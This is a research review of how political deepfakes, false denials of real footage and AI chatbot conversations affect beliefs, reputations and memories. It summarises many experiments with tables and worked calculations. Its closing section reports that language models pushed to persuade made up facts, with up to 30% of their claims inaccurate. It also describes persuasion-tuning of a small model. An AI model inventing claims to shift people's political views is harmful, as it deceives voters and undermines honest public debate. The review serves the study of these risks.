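*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that fake video persuades more than fake text. In the experiment, 2,085 people saw fake material implicating an innocent politician in a scandal about sex, corruption or prejudice. Fake videos substantially damaged the politician's reputation, but text-only fakes did not. The videos affected participants' attitudes, emotions and voting intentions, and cheapfakes did as much harm as deepfakes.

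The type of scandal might explain why this result differs from Warren's. Barari and colleagues used a single invented story about her, which can be unusually strong or weak in a particular format, whereas Dan used several. The choice of outcome can't explain the difference, because both experiments measured how people felt about the politician.

A more likely explanation is that Dan's politician was fictitious, as Weikmann and colleagues point out. Most Americans had an opinion of Warren by late 2020, so one more item could shift it only a little, and differences between formats would be smaller still. When a politician is unknown, almost all of a voter's information comes from the fake. A video also supplies a face and a voice that readers of the text have to imagine. If this explanation is right, fake video should have the biggest advantage over fake text in races between little-known candidates.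 A researcher could test it by attaching the same scandal to a famous politician and an invented one.

Other experiments find an advantage for video in some cases but not others. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, gave 982 Americans mocked-up news articles containing false claims. Some articles were text only, some had an AI-generated still image and some had a real video taken out of context. The format made no difference to the credibility of a false story that a missile had brought down flight MH370, the airliner that vanished in 2014. But for an invented peace deal between Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the out-of-context video was more credible than text. The AI images were rarely more credible than either text or video.

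For *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, researchers had a first-year undergraduate quickly make political deepfakes with easily available online tools, then compared the videos with text and synthetic audio in an experiment on 443 people. The deepfakes had a modest overall effect on political attitudes and no effect for one of the two stories, according to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*.

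| Experiment | Subject | Video compared with text |
|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues | Real clips, mostly about policy | More belief, slightly more agreement |
| Barari and colleagues | Elizabeth Warren | No detectable difference |
| Dan | Fictitious politician | Video did damage, text did not |
| Hameleers and van der Meer | MH370 | No detectable difference |
| Hameleers and van der Meer | Ukraine peace deal | More credible (real footage, false context) |

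In two of the three rows where video did better, the footage was real, and in the third, simple editing worked as well as AI. So none of these comparisons shows that AI made a video more persuasive than older ways of misusing film.

### Damage without belief

The Austrian experiment compared three kinds of misleading video about Ursula von der Leyen but had no text-only version. All ratings are on seven-point scales. The deepfake's credibility rating is derived from the reported differences between groups, because the printed average of 2.37 doesn't match them.

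| Version | Credibility of the post | Belief in the false claim | Von der Leyen's integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine video | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Genuine video, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

Weikmann and colleagues made the cheapfake by splicing in audio from another interview. It raised belief in the false claim at least as much as the deepfake did. Only the deepfake clearly lowered ratings of von der Leyen's integrity compared with the genuine video. But the 0.21-point gap between the two fakes' integrity ratings could easily be due to chance, so the result doesn't contradict Dan's finding that deepfakes and cheapfakes did equal harm.

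Hameleers, van der Meer, Tulin and Dobber also found, in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), that a fake can hurt its target without convincing most viewers. They tested more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands in three surveys over one week in 2021. According to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026), the American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, appearing to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, delivering an extreme anti-immigrant monologue.

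Participants in both countries found the deepfakes far less believable than genuine speeches, yet thought worse of Pelosi and Buma after watching them. Americans who saw the Pelosi video twice rated her even lower, although they found it no more believable the second time. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the week.

The average believability rating can be low even if a minority of participants believed the deepfake completely, and that minority could account for much of the drop. People also mean different things by "credible". In the Dutch experiment reported in *Do (microtargeted) deepfakes have real effects on political attitudes?*, 84 participants rated the deepfake low on authenticity or credibility, but when asked why, only 12 mentioned that someone had probably manipulated it. Others wrote that no politician is credible.

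Weikmann and colleagues found no sign that people who found a fake more credible were more likely to believe its claim. This supports the idea that a clip can leave an impression even on viewers who doubt it. But the analysis was exploratory, and the researchers asked about credibility and belief in the same sitting, so the result can't establish how the impression forms.

Fake video may affect people partly through their emotions. *Deepfakes' Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact* (Kang and Valadez, 2025) pooled 24 experiments, covering 20,685 people in 10 countries, and found that deepfakes heightened emotions. Kang thinks deepfakes are powerful less because they fool people than because they stir people's emotions, according to UT San Antonio's *Feeling more and believing less*.

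### Supporters, opponents and the floor

The Pelosi and Buma deepfakes lowered the two politicians' ratings most among people who had initially supported them, and barely changed ratings among those who already disliked them. The videos did not shift wider political beliefs. Americans who watched the fake Pelosi praise the rioters' cause, for example, did not become more favourable to the riot.

This seems to be the opposite of hardening, since supporters lowered their ratings after seeing unwelcome material about their own side, and opponents did not become more hostile. The result for supporters is much more informative, because people who like a politician usually have room on the scale to move either way. Most opponents had already given very low ratings, so they had little room to go lower, which researchers call a floor effect.

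For example, suppose a clip lowers everyone's real warmth towards a politician by 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Supporters start at 8 and answer 6 afterwards. Half the opponents start at 1 and half at 0, and all of them answer 0 afterwards because the scale goes no lower. The average recorded drop is 2 points among supporters and only half a point among opponents, so supporters appear four times as responsive. The gap between the camps also appears to shrink, from 7.5 points to 6, although the clip affected both equally.

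A floor effect therefore hides the hardening a forger might want, in which people who already dislike a politician come to loathe them. We can't tell from the lack of measured change among Pelosi's opponents whether they hardened. A researcher could find out by asking them a question where their answers could still become more negative, such as how much they would donate to defeat her.

Ratings can also miss backfire at the other end of the scale, because a supporter who starts at 10 can't go higher. Pelosi's and Buma's supporters lowered their ratings on average, which shows only that backfire was not their typical reaction.

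The content of the clips may also explain the pattern. These fakes showed moderate or left-leaning politicians voicing right-wing views, which would offend their own voters most. Some of Pelosi's opponents may even have liked what she appeared to say. A fake clip of a politician taking a bribe would look bad to voters on both sides, so their reactions might differ in another way.

The von der Leyen experiment fits this explanation. The average rating of her integrity was near the middle of the scale, so most critics could still rate her lower. The deepfake showed her welcoming Christian refugees. People with stronger anti-immigration attitudes judged her more harshly after watching it, although they did not find it more credible. This analysis was unplanned, so it needs repeating.

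The earlier Dutch experiment seems to contradict the finding about supporters. In October 2019, 278 people watched either a genuine clip of a Christian Democratic politician or a deepfake in which he joked about the crucifixion. On a seven-point scale, people who had not voted for his party in the previous five years rated him 0.42 points lower after the deepfake, while those who had voted for it rated him only 0.06 points lower. The researchers suggested that motivated reasoning had protected the party's voters.

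Only 60 participants had voted for the party, though. Calculated from the published averages and spreads, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect on them runs from a fall of about 0.5 points to a rise of about 0.4, so they could have reacted as strongly as everyone else. The difference between the two groups' reactions could also be due to chance.

The results for smaller groups are stranger. Among the 24 very religious people who had voted for the party, those who saw the deepfake rated the politician 0.71 points lower and the party 1.2 points lower on an eleven-point scale. The researchers took this as a sign that campaigns could make a deepfake more effective by aiming it at the people it would offend most. But subtracting this group from the party's voters as a whole implies that the other 36 rated the politician about 0.4 points higher after the deepfake than after the genuine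 clip. Someone could report that increase as backfire, though it would be no more reliable than the result for the 24. The Pelosi and Buma experiment was more than ten times as large, so it deserves more weight on how supporters respond.

### Whether people can tell

Political experiments usually show people one fake and measure how they react, while detection experiments ask people to sort fakes from genuine material. *As good as chance* combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found that people were right 55.5 per cent of the time (confidence interval 48.9 to 62.1), compared with about 50 per cent expected from guessing.

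| Type of material | Accuracy (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1 | 38.2 to 83.2 |
| Video | 57.3 | 47.8 to 66.6 |
| Images | 53.2 | 42.1 to 64.6 |
| Text | 52.0 | 37.4 to 65.9 |

The paper describes human detection as at chance because every interval includes 50 per cent, but the data are also compatible with modest skill, particularly for video. Even a viewer with 57 per cent accuracy on both real and fake clips would learn little from their own judgement. If they initially gave a clip an even chance of being fake and then judged it fake, the probability should rise only from 50 to 57 per cent.

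The same paper also calculated a 39 per cent chance of detecting a deepfake. The two figures are compatible if people tend to assume that what they see is real. If half the items were fake, someone who caught 39 per cent of the fakes and recognised 72 per cent of the genuine items would be right 55.5 per cent of the time. Training with feedback, help from AI and exaggerating the flaws in fakes raised average accuracy to 65 per cent.

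Detection accuracy varies widely between studies. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a review of 40 studies, found that it varied with the quality of the fake and with viewers' cognitive ability and analytical thinking. Tests may overstate how well people detect fakes in ordinary viewing, because participants know that some items are fake, which a person scrolling through a feed may not consider. But tests may also understate it, because a clip of a stranger's face has no wider context, whereas a voter watching a video of Trump resigning can ask whether he would really do so.

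Poor detection doesn't mean that deepfakes persuade better than other falsehoods. Pooled detection accuracy was no higher for text than for video, and an invented written story has no visual flaws to spot. To measure what video adds, researchers need to test the same claim in another format as well. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, reviewed 22 papers on how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories and behaviour. Many lacked this comparison, and the reviewers judged the evidence for a unique persuasive effect inconclusive.

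The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* (2026) summarises a larger synthesis published that year by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific consortium based in Switzerland. The panel pooled 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. People in more recent studies found AI-generated text more accurate and credible than people in older studies did, but they were more sceptical of visual misinformation, including deepfakes.

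Valenzuela and Herasimenka, who both work with the panel, conclude in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (2026) that text is now the more immediate danger. The trend is useful evidence against treating deepfakes as the main threat, but it comes from comparing studies that used different fakes on different people, so changing audiences may not be its only cause. It also concerns only credibility, not damage to reputations.

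### What better video generators might change

Much of this evidence is older than its publication dates suggest. The Pelosi and Buma paper appeared in March 2026, but its participants watched clips from 2021 or earlier that used voice actors and had small visual glitches. Weikmann and colleagues collected their data in 2023, using the phone app Reface and a voice imitator. The search for detection studies ended in October 2024. According to the World Economic Forum, by 2026 deepfakes had lost their telltale glitches and anyone with a smartphone could make them. Valenzuela and Herasimenka acknowledge that generative AI changes within months, much faster than the years it takes to do research.

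Findings that depend on visible flaws are the most likely to go out of date. Detection rates for video are still above chance and could fall. The credibility gap between deepfakes and genuine footage could also close, and Weikmann and colleagues cite experiments in which high-quality deepfakes were already as credible as authentic video. Cheapfakes and deepfakes may have done equal harm partly because the deepfakes were poor. In the undergraduate's experiment, using a paid service that produced better fakes raised the share of people who falsely remembered the event from 14 to 25 per cent.

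Better video generators are less likely to make Wittenberg and colleagues' results outdated, because their clips were already real. On policy opinions, a flawless fake should therefore have roughly the same advantage over a transcript as the real video did, about 0.1 SD. The advantage could be smaller if viewers learn that flawless fakes are common and start to distrust all video. It could be larger for scandals about unknown politicians, which the experiment did not cover.

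Better pictures also can't make an unlikely event plausible. The fake video of a missile attack on Tel Aviv fooled a former French ambassador in March 2026, days after American and Israeli strikes on Iran had given viewers reason to expect retaliation. Valenzuela and Herasimenka report that hundreds of accounts shared it. A forger can exploit such expectations, but a clip that only confirms them may do little to change anyone's opinion.

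*Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants found a highly realistic deepfake of a prominent Democrat much more credible when its content was plausible, but the implausible versions did more damage to the politician's standing.

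## What remains after a fake is exposed, and what happens when real footage is called fake

People who rated a politician lower after watching an implausible deepfake had only their own doubts to suggest that it was fake. In a stricter test, researchers tell viewers that a video is fake and then measure whether it still affects them. Unbiased viewers should return to their earlier beliefs, but many people do not. Psychologists had studied this continued influence of false information well before deepfakes existed.

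In 1994, Johnson and Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said a cupboard had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said it had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain details of the fire, such as the thick smoke. They did so less often if the correction also gave another cause, such as arson.

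That result suggests that a correction leaves a gap in people's account of what happened. They want to know what caused the fire, and a discredited cause can seem better than none. The other main explanation is that people store both the claim and the correction but fail to retrieve the correction, because the claim is more vivid or familiar and comes to mind more easily. If gaps are responsible, the effect should appear straight away, even in people who know that the claim is false, and a replacement story should shrink it. If retrieval is responsible, the effect should grow as the correction fades from memory, and a reminder should shrink it.

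### Deepfakes shown with a warning

The European Union's AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, which helps only if viewers can disregard a video they know to be fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether viewers can do this in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In the first two of their three experiments, Americans watched a one-minute video of John Carter, a fictional local official, apparently admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Some saw an actor's real performance, and others saw a deepfake with another actor's face. In a control version, noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession.

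Some participants first read either a general warning that deepfakes exist or a specific warning that this video was a deepfake. Afterwards they rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The second experiment, with 275 people, included every combination.

| Video and warning | Average guilt rating | Thought Carter guilty because of the video (%) |
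|---|---|---|
| Control, confession inaudible | −0.29 | 10.4 |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 86.5 |
| Deepfake, general warning | 0.73 | 62.5 |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 47.1 |
| Real video, no warning | 2.18 | 89.7 |
| Real video, general warning | 1.49 | 82.1 |
| Real video, specific (false) warning | 1.29 | 65.8 |

The deepfake raised the guilt rating over the control video by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with the specific warning, so the warning removed a little over 60 per cent of the effect. That estimate is imprecise because each group had only 34 to 48 people. The third experiment, in Britain, used an AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing that she had been seen eating meat. A specific warning cut the share of participants who believed the confession because of the video from 87.5 to 56 per cent.

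Some participants may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at those who said the video was a deepfake. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the deepfake with a specific warning said so. Their average guilt rating was 0.87, the same as for all 75, and 54 per cent of them relied on the video to conclude that Carter was guilty.

This looks like a plain error, but some of it could be reasonable. The 52 seem to include people who answered only that the video was "maybe" a deepfake. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the confession is real, and would put Carter's guilt at 50 per cent if it is fake. The viewer's overall estimate should then be

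(1/3 × 100%) + (2/3 × 50%) ≈ 67%

The task was also odd because participants had to judge a fictional man from a video that was fake within the fiction. Some may have treated Carter like a film character, whom viewers can consider guilty even though they know the film is made up. Clark and Lewandowsky say they can't rule this out, though no participant's written explanation suggested such confusion.

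*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from two larger experiments. The researchers recruited 1,250 British adults for each. Participants read about a hit-and-run crash, and most then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. A warning that the clip was a deepfake and "likely to be false" lowered belief in the politician's guilt, but belief stayed higher than among people who had seen no clip.

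In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. When viewers were both warned about the clip and told of the fraud convictions, it still had about half the effect it had when they heard the witness was a doctor and got no warning. The warning's wording did not rule out the accusation, so here too an unbiased viewer might have kept a little suspicion.

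Spearing and colleagues favour the gap explanation. Someone must have been driving in the crash they used, and the clip supplied the only suspect. A good test would be to name another driver in the warning and see whether suspicion of the politician disappears. The explanation fits the bribery video less well, because Carter's confession was the only sign that a crime had taken place. Forgetting is an unlikely cause in either case, since participants read the warning only minutes before they answered.

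Over longer periods, retrieval probably matters more. Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021) showed 541 people political headlines, with warnings on the false ones. Warnings placed before the false headlines worked very well at first, and even removed people's tendency to believe headlines that suited their party. When participants saw the headlines again two weeks later without warnings, many believed the false ones, and the partisan tendency had returned.

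Dan found that fact-checks of political deepfakes reduced the damage to a politician, but Petrova reports that fact-checks did not fully repair the reputations of Pelosi and Buma.

None of these results shows beliefs hardening. Participants had no view of John Carter before the experiment, and the warnings moved people towards the truth. The headline study comes closer, because partisans went back to believing fakes that favoured their side, but it didn't measure whether their attachment to that side had grown.

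### False memories of political events

People may also come to "remember" an invented event. *Face/Off*, a 2023 study of deepfaked film clips, gives one explanation: people remember partly by inferring where a mental image came from. Someone who can clearly picture a handshake and finds it plausible may conclude that they saw it on the news.

Frenda, Knowles and colleagues (2013) used doctored photographs to test whether people would remember political events that never happened. They asked 5,269 people about three real events and one of five invented ones, each with a picture. About half said they remembered the invented event, and 27 per cent said they had seen it on the news. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to remember Barack Obama shaking hands with the president of Iran, while liberals were more likely to remember George W. Bush on holiday with a baseball star during Hurricane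 Katrina.

Murphy, Loftus and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern during a real campaign. In the week before Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion, they showed 3,140 voters six news reports, two of them fabricated. Nearly half reported remembering at least one of the fabricated events. Supporters of legal abortion more often remembered an invented scandal about the "no" campaign, and opponents more often remembered one about the "yes" campaign. When the researchers then warned that some stories might be false, the share who reported remembering a fabricated event fell only slightly.

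As with the genuine clips of Obama and Trump, this split doesn't prove motivated reasoning, because different prior beliefs could also produce it. These figures also don't show how many people formed a vivid memory. Someone who sees a photograph in a survey may assume the event happened and say they remember it to avoid seeming ignorant. A false memory of the other side's misconduct could still harden a partisan's commitment by giving them one more apparent reason for it. To show that it does, researchers would have to measure people's commitments before and after the memory forms.

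Video seems to add little to this effect. In the experiment with deepfakes made by an undergraduate, 6 per cent of people falsely remembered the event after reading a text version, according to PsyPost, compared with 14 to 25 per cent after a deepfake, depending on its quality. But *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* concludes that the deepfakes were not consistently more effective than text. In a larger study at the same university, with more than 2,000 people, the rates were 23 per cent for deepfakes and 22 per cent for text, according to The Journal's *People who watched deepfakes of Irish politicians formed false memories*. People's stated intention to vote for the politician fell by 4 per cent after the deepfake and by 13 per cent after the text.

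Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories* reports a similar result for films. Nearly half of about 440 people claimed to remember remakes that never existed, such as *The Matrix* with Will Smith. Written descriptions of the remakes produced false memories as often as deepfaked clips did.

In a follow-up with 300 people, the researchers also found that the undergraduate's deepfakes caused no lasting change in beliefs or memories once they had explained the deception. When participants returned after a week, between 86 and 92 per cent correctly identified the fake story from the first experiment. This is a better outcome than in the headline study, perhaps because a researcher's full explanation is easier to remember than a label. Few people who see a fake online will get such an explanation.

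### The politician who says it is fake

A politician caught on a genuine recording can try to benefit from this suspicion by falsely suggesting that the recording is fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with 15,287 Americans that measured how much politicians gain from this lie. Participants watched a video or read a transcript of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then read an invented response in which the politician either said that so much false material was circulating that nobody could know what was true, or blamed opponents for spreading a fake. A control group read no response.

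| Gain in support compared with silence (SD) | Text, four experiments | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can know what is true" | 0.17 | Not detectable | Not detectable |
| "My opponents are behind this" | 0.21 | Not detectable | 0.14 |

In the first experiment, 44 per cent of people who read only about the scandal said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who also read one of the two lies. Lying was much less effective when the scandal was on video, and only one of the four video tests found a gain for the politician.

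The lie worked on people from both parties. Blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 SD among members of the politician's own party and 0.17 SD among members of the other party. Schiff and colleagues had expected some of the politician's opponents to punish the claim, but found no sign of this. Supporters who heard the lie liked the politician more than supporters who didn't hear it. This isn't necessarily hardening, because nobody measured their support before the scandal. The lie may have only restored part of the support the politician had lost.

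How the lie works is unclear. In the last experiment, researchers asked whether the politician had really made the remark, and 44 per cent of the control group said yes, compared with about 36 per cent of those who read either lie. Earlier experiments used a vaguer question and found no reliable change in belief. Some people may have believed the scandal was real but liked that the politician fought back.

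Calling a scandal misinformation may not work much better than simply denying it. In a separate experiment on a scandal reported in text, the misinformation claim raised support by 0.10 SD more than an apology did, but by just 0.06 SD more than a plain denial, a difference that could be due to chance. Politicians have always been able to deny what they said, and this comparison gives little sign that public worry about fakes has made that lie more effective.

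The video results are the most likely to be out of date, because they predate today's video generators. In the 2021 experiment, 22 per cent of participants had not heard of deepfakes, and by late 2022 the figure was 8 per cent. A viewer who thinks convincing video is easy to forge has more reason to believe a claim that real footage is fake.

In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel tested video again for *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (2026). They showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, real footage of one of two little-known American state politicians slurring their words, with a claim that the politician had been drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a statement that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, those who read the deepfake claim rated the two politicians 4.39 and 4.07, while those who read the apology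 rated them 2.97 and 3.01. The deepfake claim also made people more inclined to think the footage had been manipulated.

These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to, because the two studies made different comparisons. Schiff and colleagues compared lying about a video with staying silent, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with apologising. An apology confirms the scandal, so the gap of about 1.2 points combines any benefit of lying with the harm a politician suffers by confessing. Grohmann and colleagues' analysis suggests that this harm may be large, because the belief that the video was manipulated accounted for only 0.20 points of the gap. A third group that read no response would have shown whether lying helped the politician by itself.

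Clark and Lewandowsky compared people who were falsely warned that a real video was a deepfake with people who were told nothing about its authenticity. The warning reduced the share who thought Carter guilty because of his videotaped confession from 90 to 66 per cent. For the influencer's confession, the share fell only from 83 to 79 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The warning seemed to come from the social media platform, so a politician's own denial might have less effect.

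Politicians can also make vaguer claims that are harder to check. After riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of amplifying AI-generated images of the unrest. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that he did not identify the images. The accusation may have been accurate, but without examples nobody could tell which footage to distrust.

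### Doubt that spreads to genuine footage

Recordings can become less convincing as evidence even when no one lies about them. Vaccari and Chadwick made an early case for this in 2020. They showed about 2,000 British adults versions of a well-known deepfake of Obama insulting Donald Trump. Only about one in six believed Obama had said the words, but about a third were unsure, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. Clark and Lewandowsky point out that participants may already have known the clip, and that the study lacked a control group that saw no deepfake.

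Later experiments give only partial support. Grohmann and colleagues did not find that a single false claim of fakery lowered trust in the media, and neither did Schiff and colleagues when they compared such a claim with silence. It is easier to make people doubt the particular recording. In the bribery experiment, the general warning lowered the guilt rating for Carter's real confession from 2.18 to 1.49, although it did not make people more likely to call the video a deepfake. Spearing and colleagues found that their warning also reduced people's trust in the voiceover about the witness.

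People looking for fakes often suspect genuine material. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British experiment in which 21.6 per cent of participants picked out the one deepfake among five videos, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing. People who saw only genuine videos were almost as likely to report something unusual as those who saw a deepfake. In the first experiment with the undergraduate's deepfakes, a third of participants called a true story fake.

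Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, analysed about 100 of the most-liked replies to each of two posts on X about Sudan's civil war. One post carried a recording, later shown to be AI-generated, in which the head of the army seemed to order attacks on civilians. Of the replies to it, 82 per cent expressed distrust and 9 per cent trust. Only about a tenth of the reasons for distrust concerned AI, while more than a third concerned the person who had posted the recording. Some people accepted the recording but argued that the orders made military sense.

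The other post came from Mubarak Ardol, a politician who falsely claimed that a leaked recording of him was AI-generated. About 91 per cent of replies expressed distrust of his claim and 2 per cent accepted it. Many people thought the inside jokes and overlapping voices were beyond what AI could do in 2023, an argument that would be much weaker now. Popular replies are a poor sample of public opinion, since people who want to mock a politician have more reason to reply than people who believe him.

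A rumour about Hemedti, the leader of the rival paramilitary force, lasted much longer. Supporters of the army said early in the war that he was dead and that any footage of him alive was AI-generated. Mohamed cites a survey by Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation. Of the 378 respondents who had seen a video of him after the rumour began, about 53 per cent thought the video was real, and the rest disbelieved it or weren't sure.

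This is the closest case so far to hardening. People who wanted Hemedti dead could dismiss any video of him as a fake. Someone who thought his forces would fake a video only if he had died could have become more certain that he was dead after watching one, by the same reasoning as the supporter who suspects a smear. But the survey did not follow people over time, so while it is evidence that many resisted real footage, it can't show whether the footage strengthened their belief.

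### Sharing a picture known to be fake

Some people don't mind that a picture is fake if they think it represents something real. After Hurricane Helene hit the south-eastern United States in 2024, an AI-generated image of a crying girl in a boat, clutching a puppy, spread on social media. Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee, was among those who posted it. When others pointed out that it was fake, she left it up and wrote that she didn't know where it had come from and that it didn't matter, because it stood for what people were going through.

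For someone who shares an image on these terms, it works more like a cartoon than evidence. Proof that the girl never existed gives that person no reason to think the storm's victims were less desperate or that the government did more to help. Clark and Lewandowsky cite an experiment in which labelling online content as AI-generated reduced belief in it but had little effect on whether people said they would engage with it. This is what we would expect if some people share things for reasons other than belief.

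Many political deepfakes may serve such purposes. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) write in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* that only a fraction of the deepfakes they have studied are deceptive. Sharing a known fake can express an already strong commitment, and defending the fake in public might strengthen that commitment. But the Helene post is one anecdote, and nobody measured what Kremer or her followers believed before and after.

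A known fake can still deceive people who encounter it later. According to Mohamed, a publicly made AI recording circulated in Sudan in March 2024 in which Hemedti appeared to plot with civilian politicians before the war. Although it had been declared AI-generated, people later shared it as authentic, and national television also broadcast it.

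## What AI conversation does to partisan views and political action

Unlike a forged video, which is the same for everyone who watches it, an AI model can answer a person's objections. Conversations with AI have moved people both towards and away from conspiracy theories. Opinions about taxes, immigration or a presidential candidate may be harder to change, because parties fight over them every day and most voters have already heard arguments from both sides.

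### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this question, which tested 19 AI models on 707 political positions with 76,977 British adults. Conversations with a model that argued for a position lasted nine minutes on average and raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points out of 100 compared with a control group. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the increase was 15.2 points. Those people weren't necessarily easier to persuade, since they had more room to move up the scale, but the result makes widespread backfire unlikely.

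The researchers also measured how much various changes added to the effect.

| Change | Extra persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025) instead of an older one (August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message written by it | 2.9 |
| Training aimed at persuasion, in freely available models | 2.3 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
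| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, so the gap between them came from the later training that OpenAI gave each one. For their own persuasion training, the researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to teach a separate model to predict how much a reply would change someone's view. At each turn, this model picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the effect of a small free model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. A propagandist therefore doesn't need access to the biggest models or a way past their safeguards.

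Giving the model a person's views, age or party affiliation added less than half a point to its persuasive effect, though many people fear that AI will tailor propaganda to each voter. This is consistent with the finding that conspiracy believers respond to evidence that addresses their own reasons, because a model can respond to what a person types without having a profile of them.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The much larger British experiments could detect differences of two or three points that a smaller study might miss, so they are better evidence that conversation helps.

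About 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. Dialogues debunking conspiracy theories had more lasting effects, perhaps because participants were less likely to hear the other side's case again.

### Many facts, some of them false

The researchers gave the models eight strategies. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to the participant's moral values did worse than that basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, a door-to-door campaigning technique that relies on listening and sharing experiences.

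Strategies that led models to make more checkable claims also tended to persuade more. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

The researchers estimated that a model with every advantage at once would raise agreement by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6 across the experiments. At 0.3 points each, the extra claims would account for most of its advantage over the average conversation:

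(22.5 − 5.6) × 0.3 ≈ 5.1 of 6.5 points

This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers randomly assigned models and instructions, not individual claims. An instruction to use facts may also change a model's tone.

The most persuasive models were less accurate. On average, about 16 per cent of claims were inaccurate, but the figure was 30 per cent for the model with every persuasive advantage. The average conversation contained about one inaccurate claim, while the most persuasive kind contained nearly seven. Telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts cut the accurate share of its claims from 78 to 62 per cent. David Rand, a senior author of the study, suspects that a model pushed to produce more facts runs out of true ones and starts inventing them, according to Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026).

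False claims don't seem to persuade better than true ones, however. Researchers told one model to use fabricated information, and this did not make it more persuasive. The test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the experiments, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. As with conspiracy theories, fabrication seems to help a persuader mainly when true facts are scarce.

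A forger can therefore be effective with text alone. Someone chatting to a model can't tell an invented statistic from a real one without looking it up, and the model can produce 20 claims within minutes. A deepfake usually offers evidence of one event, and viewers can examine it for flaws. Conversation was more persuasive than a written message by 2.9 points with GPT-4o and 3.6 with the larger GPT-4.5. If people's answers had a standard deviation (SD) of about 30 points, these advantages would be roughly 0.1 SD, similar to the advantage of real video over a transcript in changing opinions.

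None of these experiments compared a chatbot with a deepfake making the same claim. For opinions about policy, they give more reason to worry about large numbers of plausible false facts than about realistic pictures. But Dan's results suggest that video does more damage in a scandal involving an unknown politician.

### Candidates in three elections

Opinions of candidates also moved, though the size of the shift varied widely by country. Lin and colleagues tested this in experiments published in *Nature* at the same time as the *Science* paper. About two months before the 2024 American election, 2,306 people rated their preference between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for one of the two. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew the model would try to persuade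 them.

The model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Rand told Scientific American that a couple of points was "not a huge effect", but according to Waldron, the shift among Trump voters was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections.

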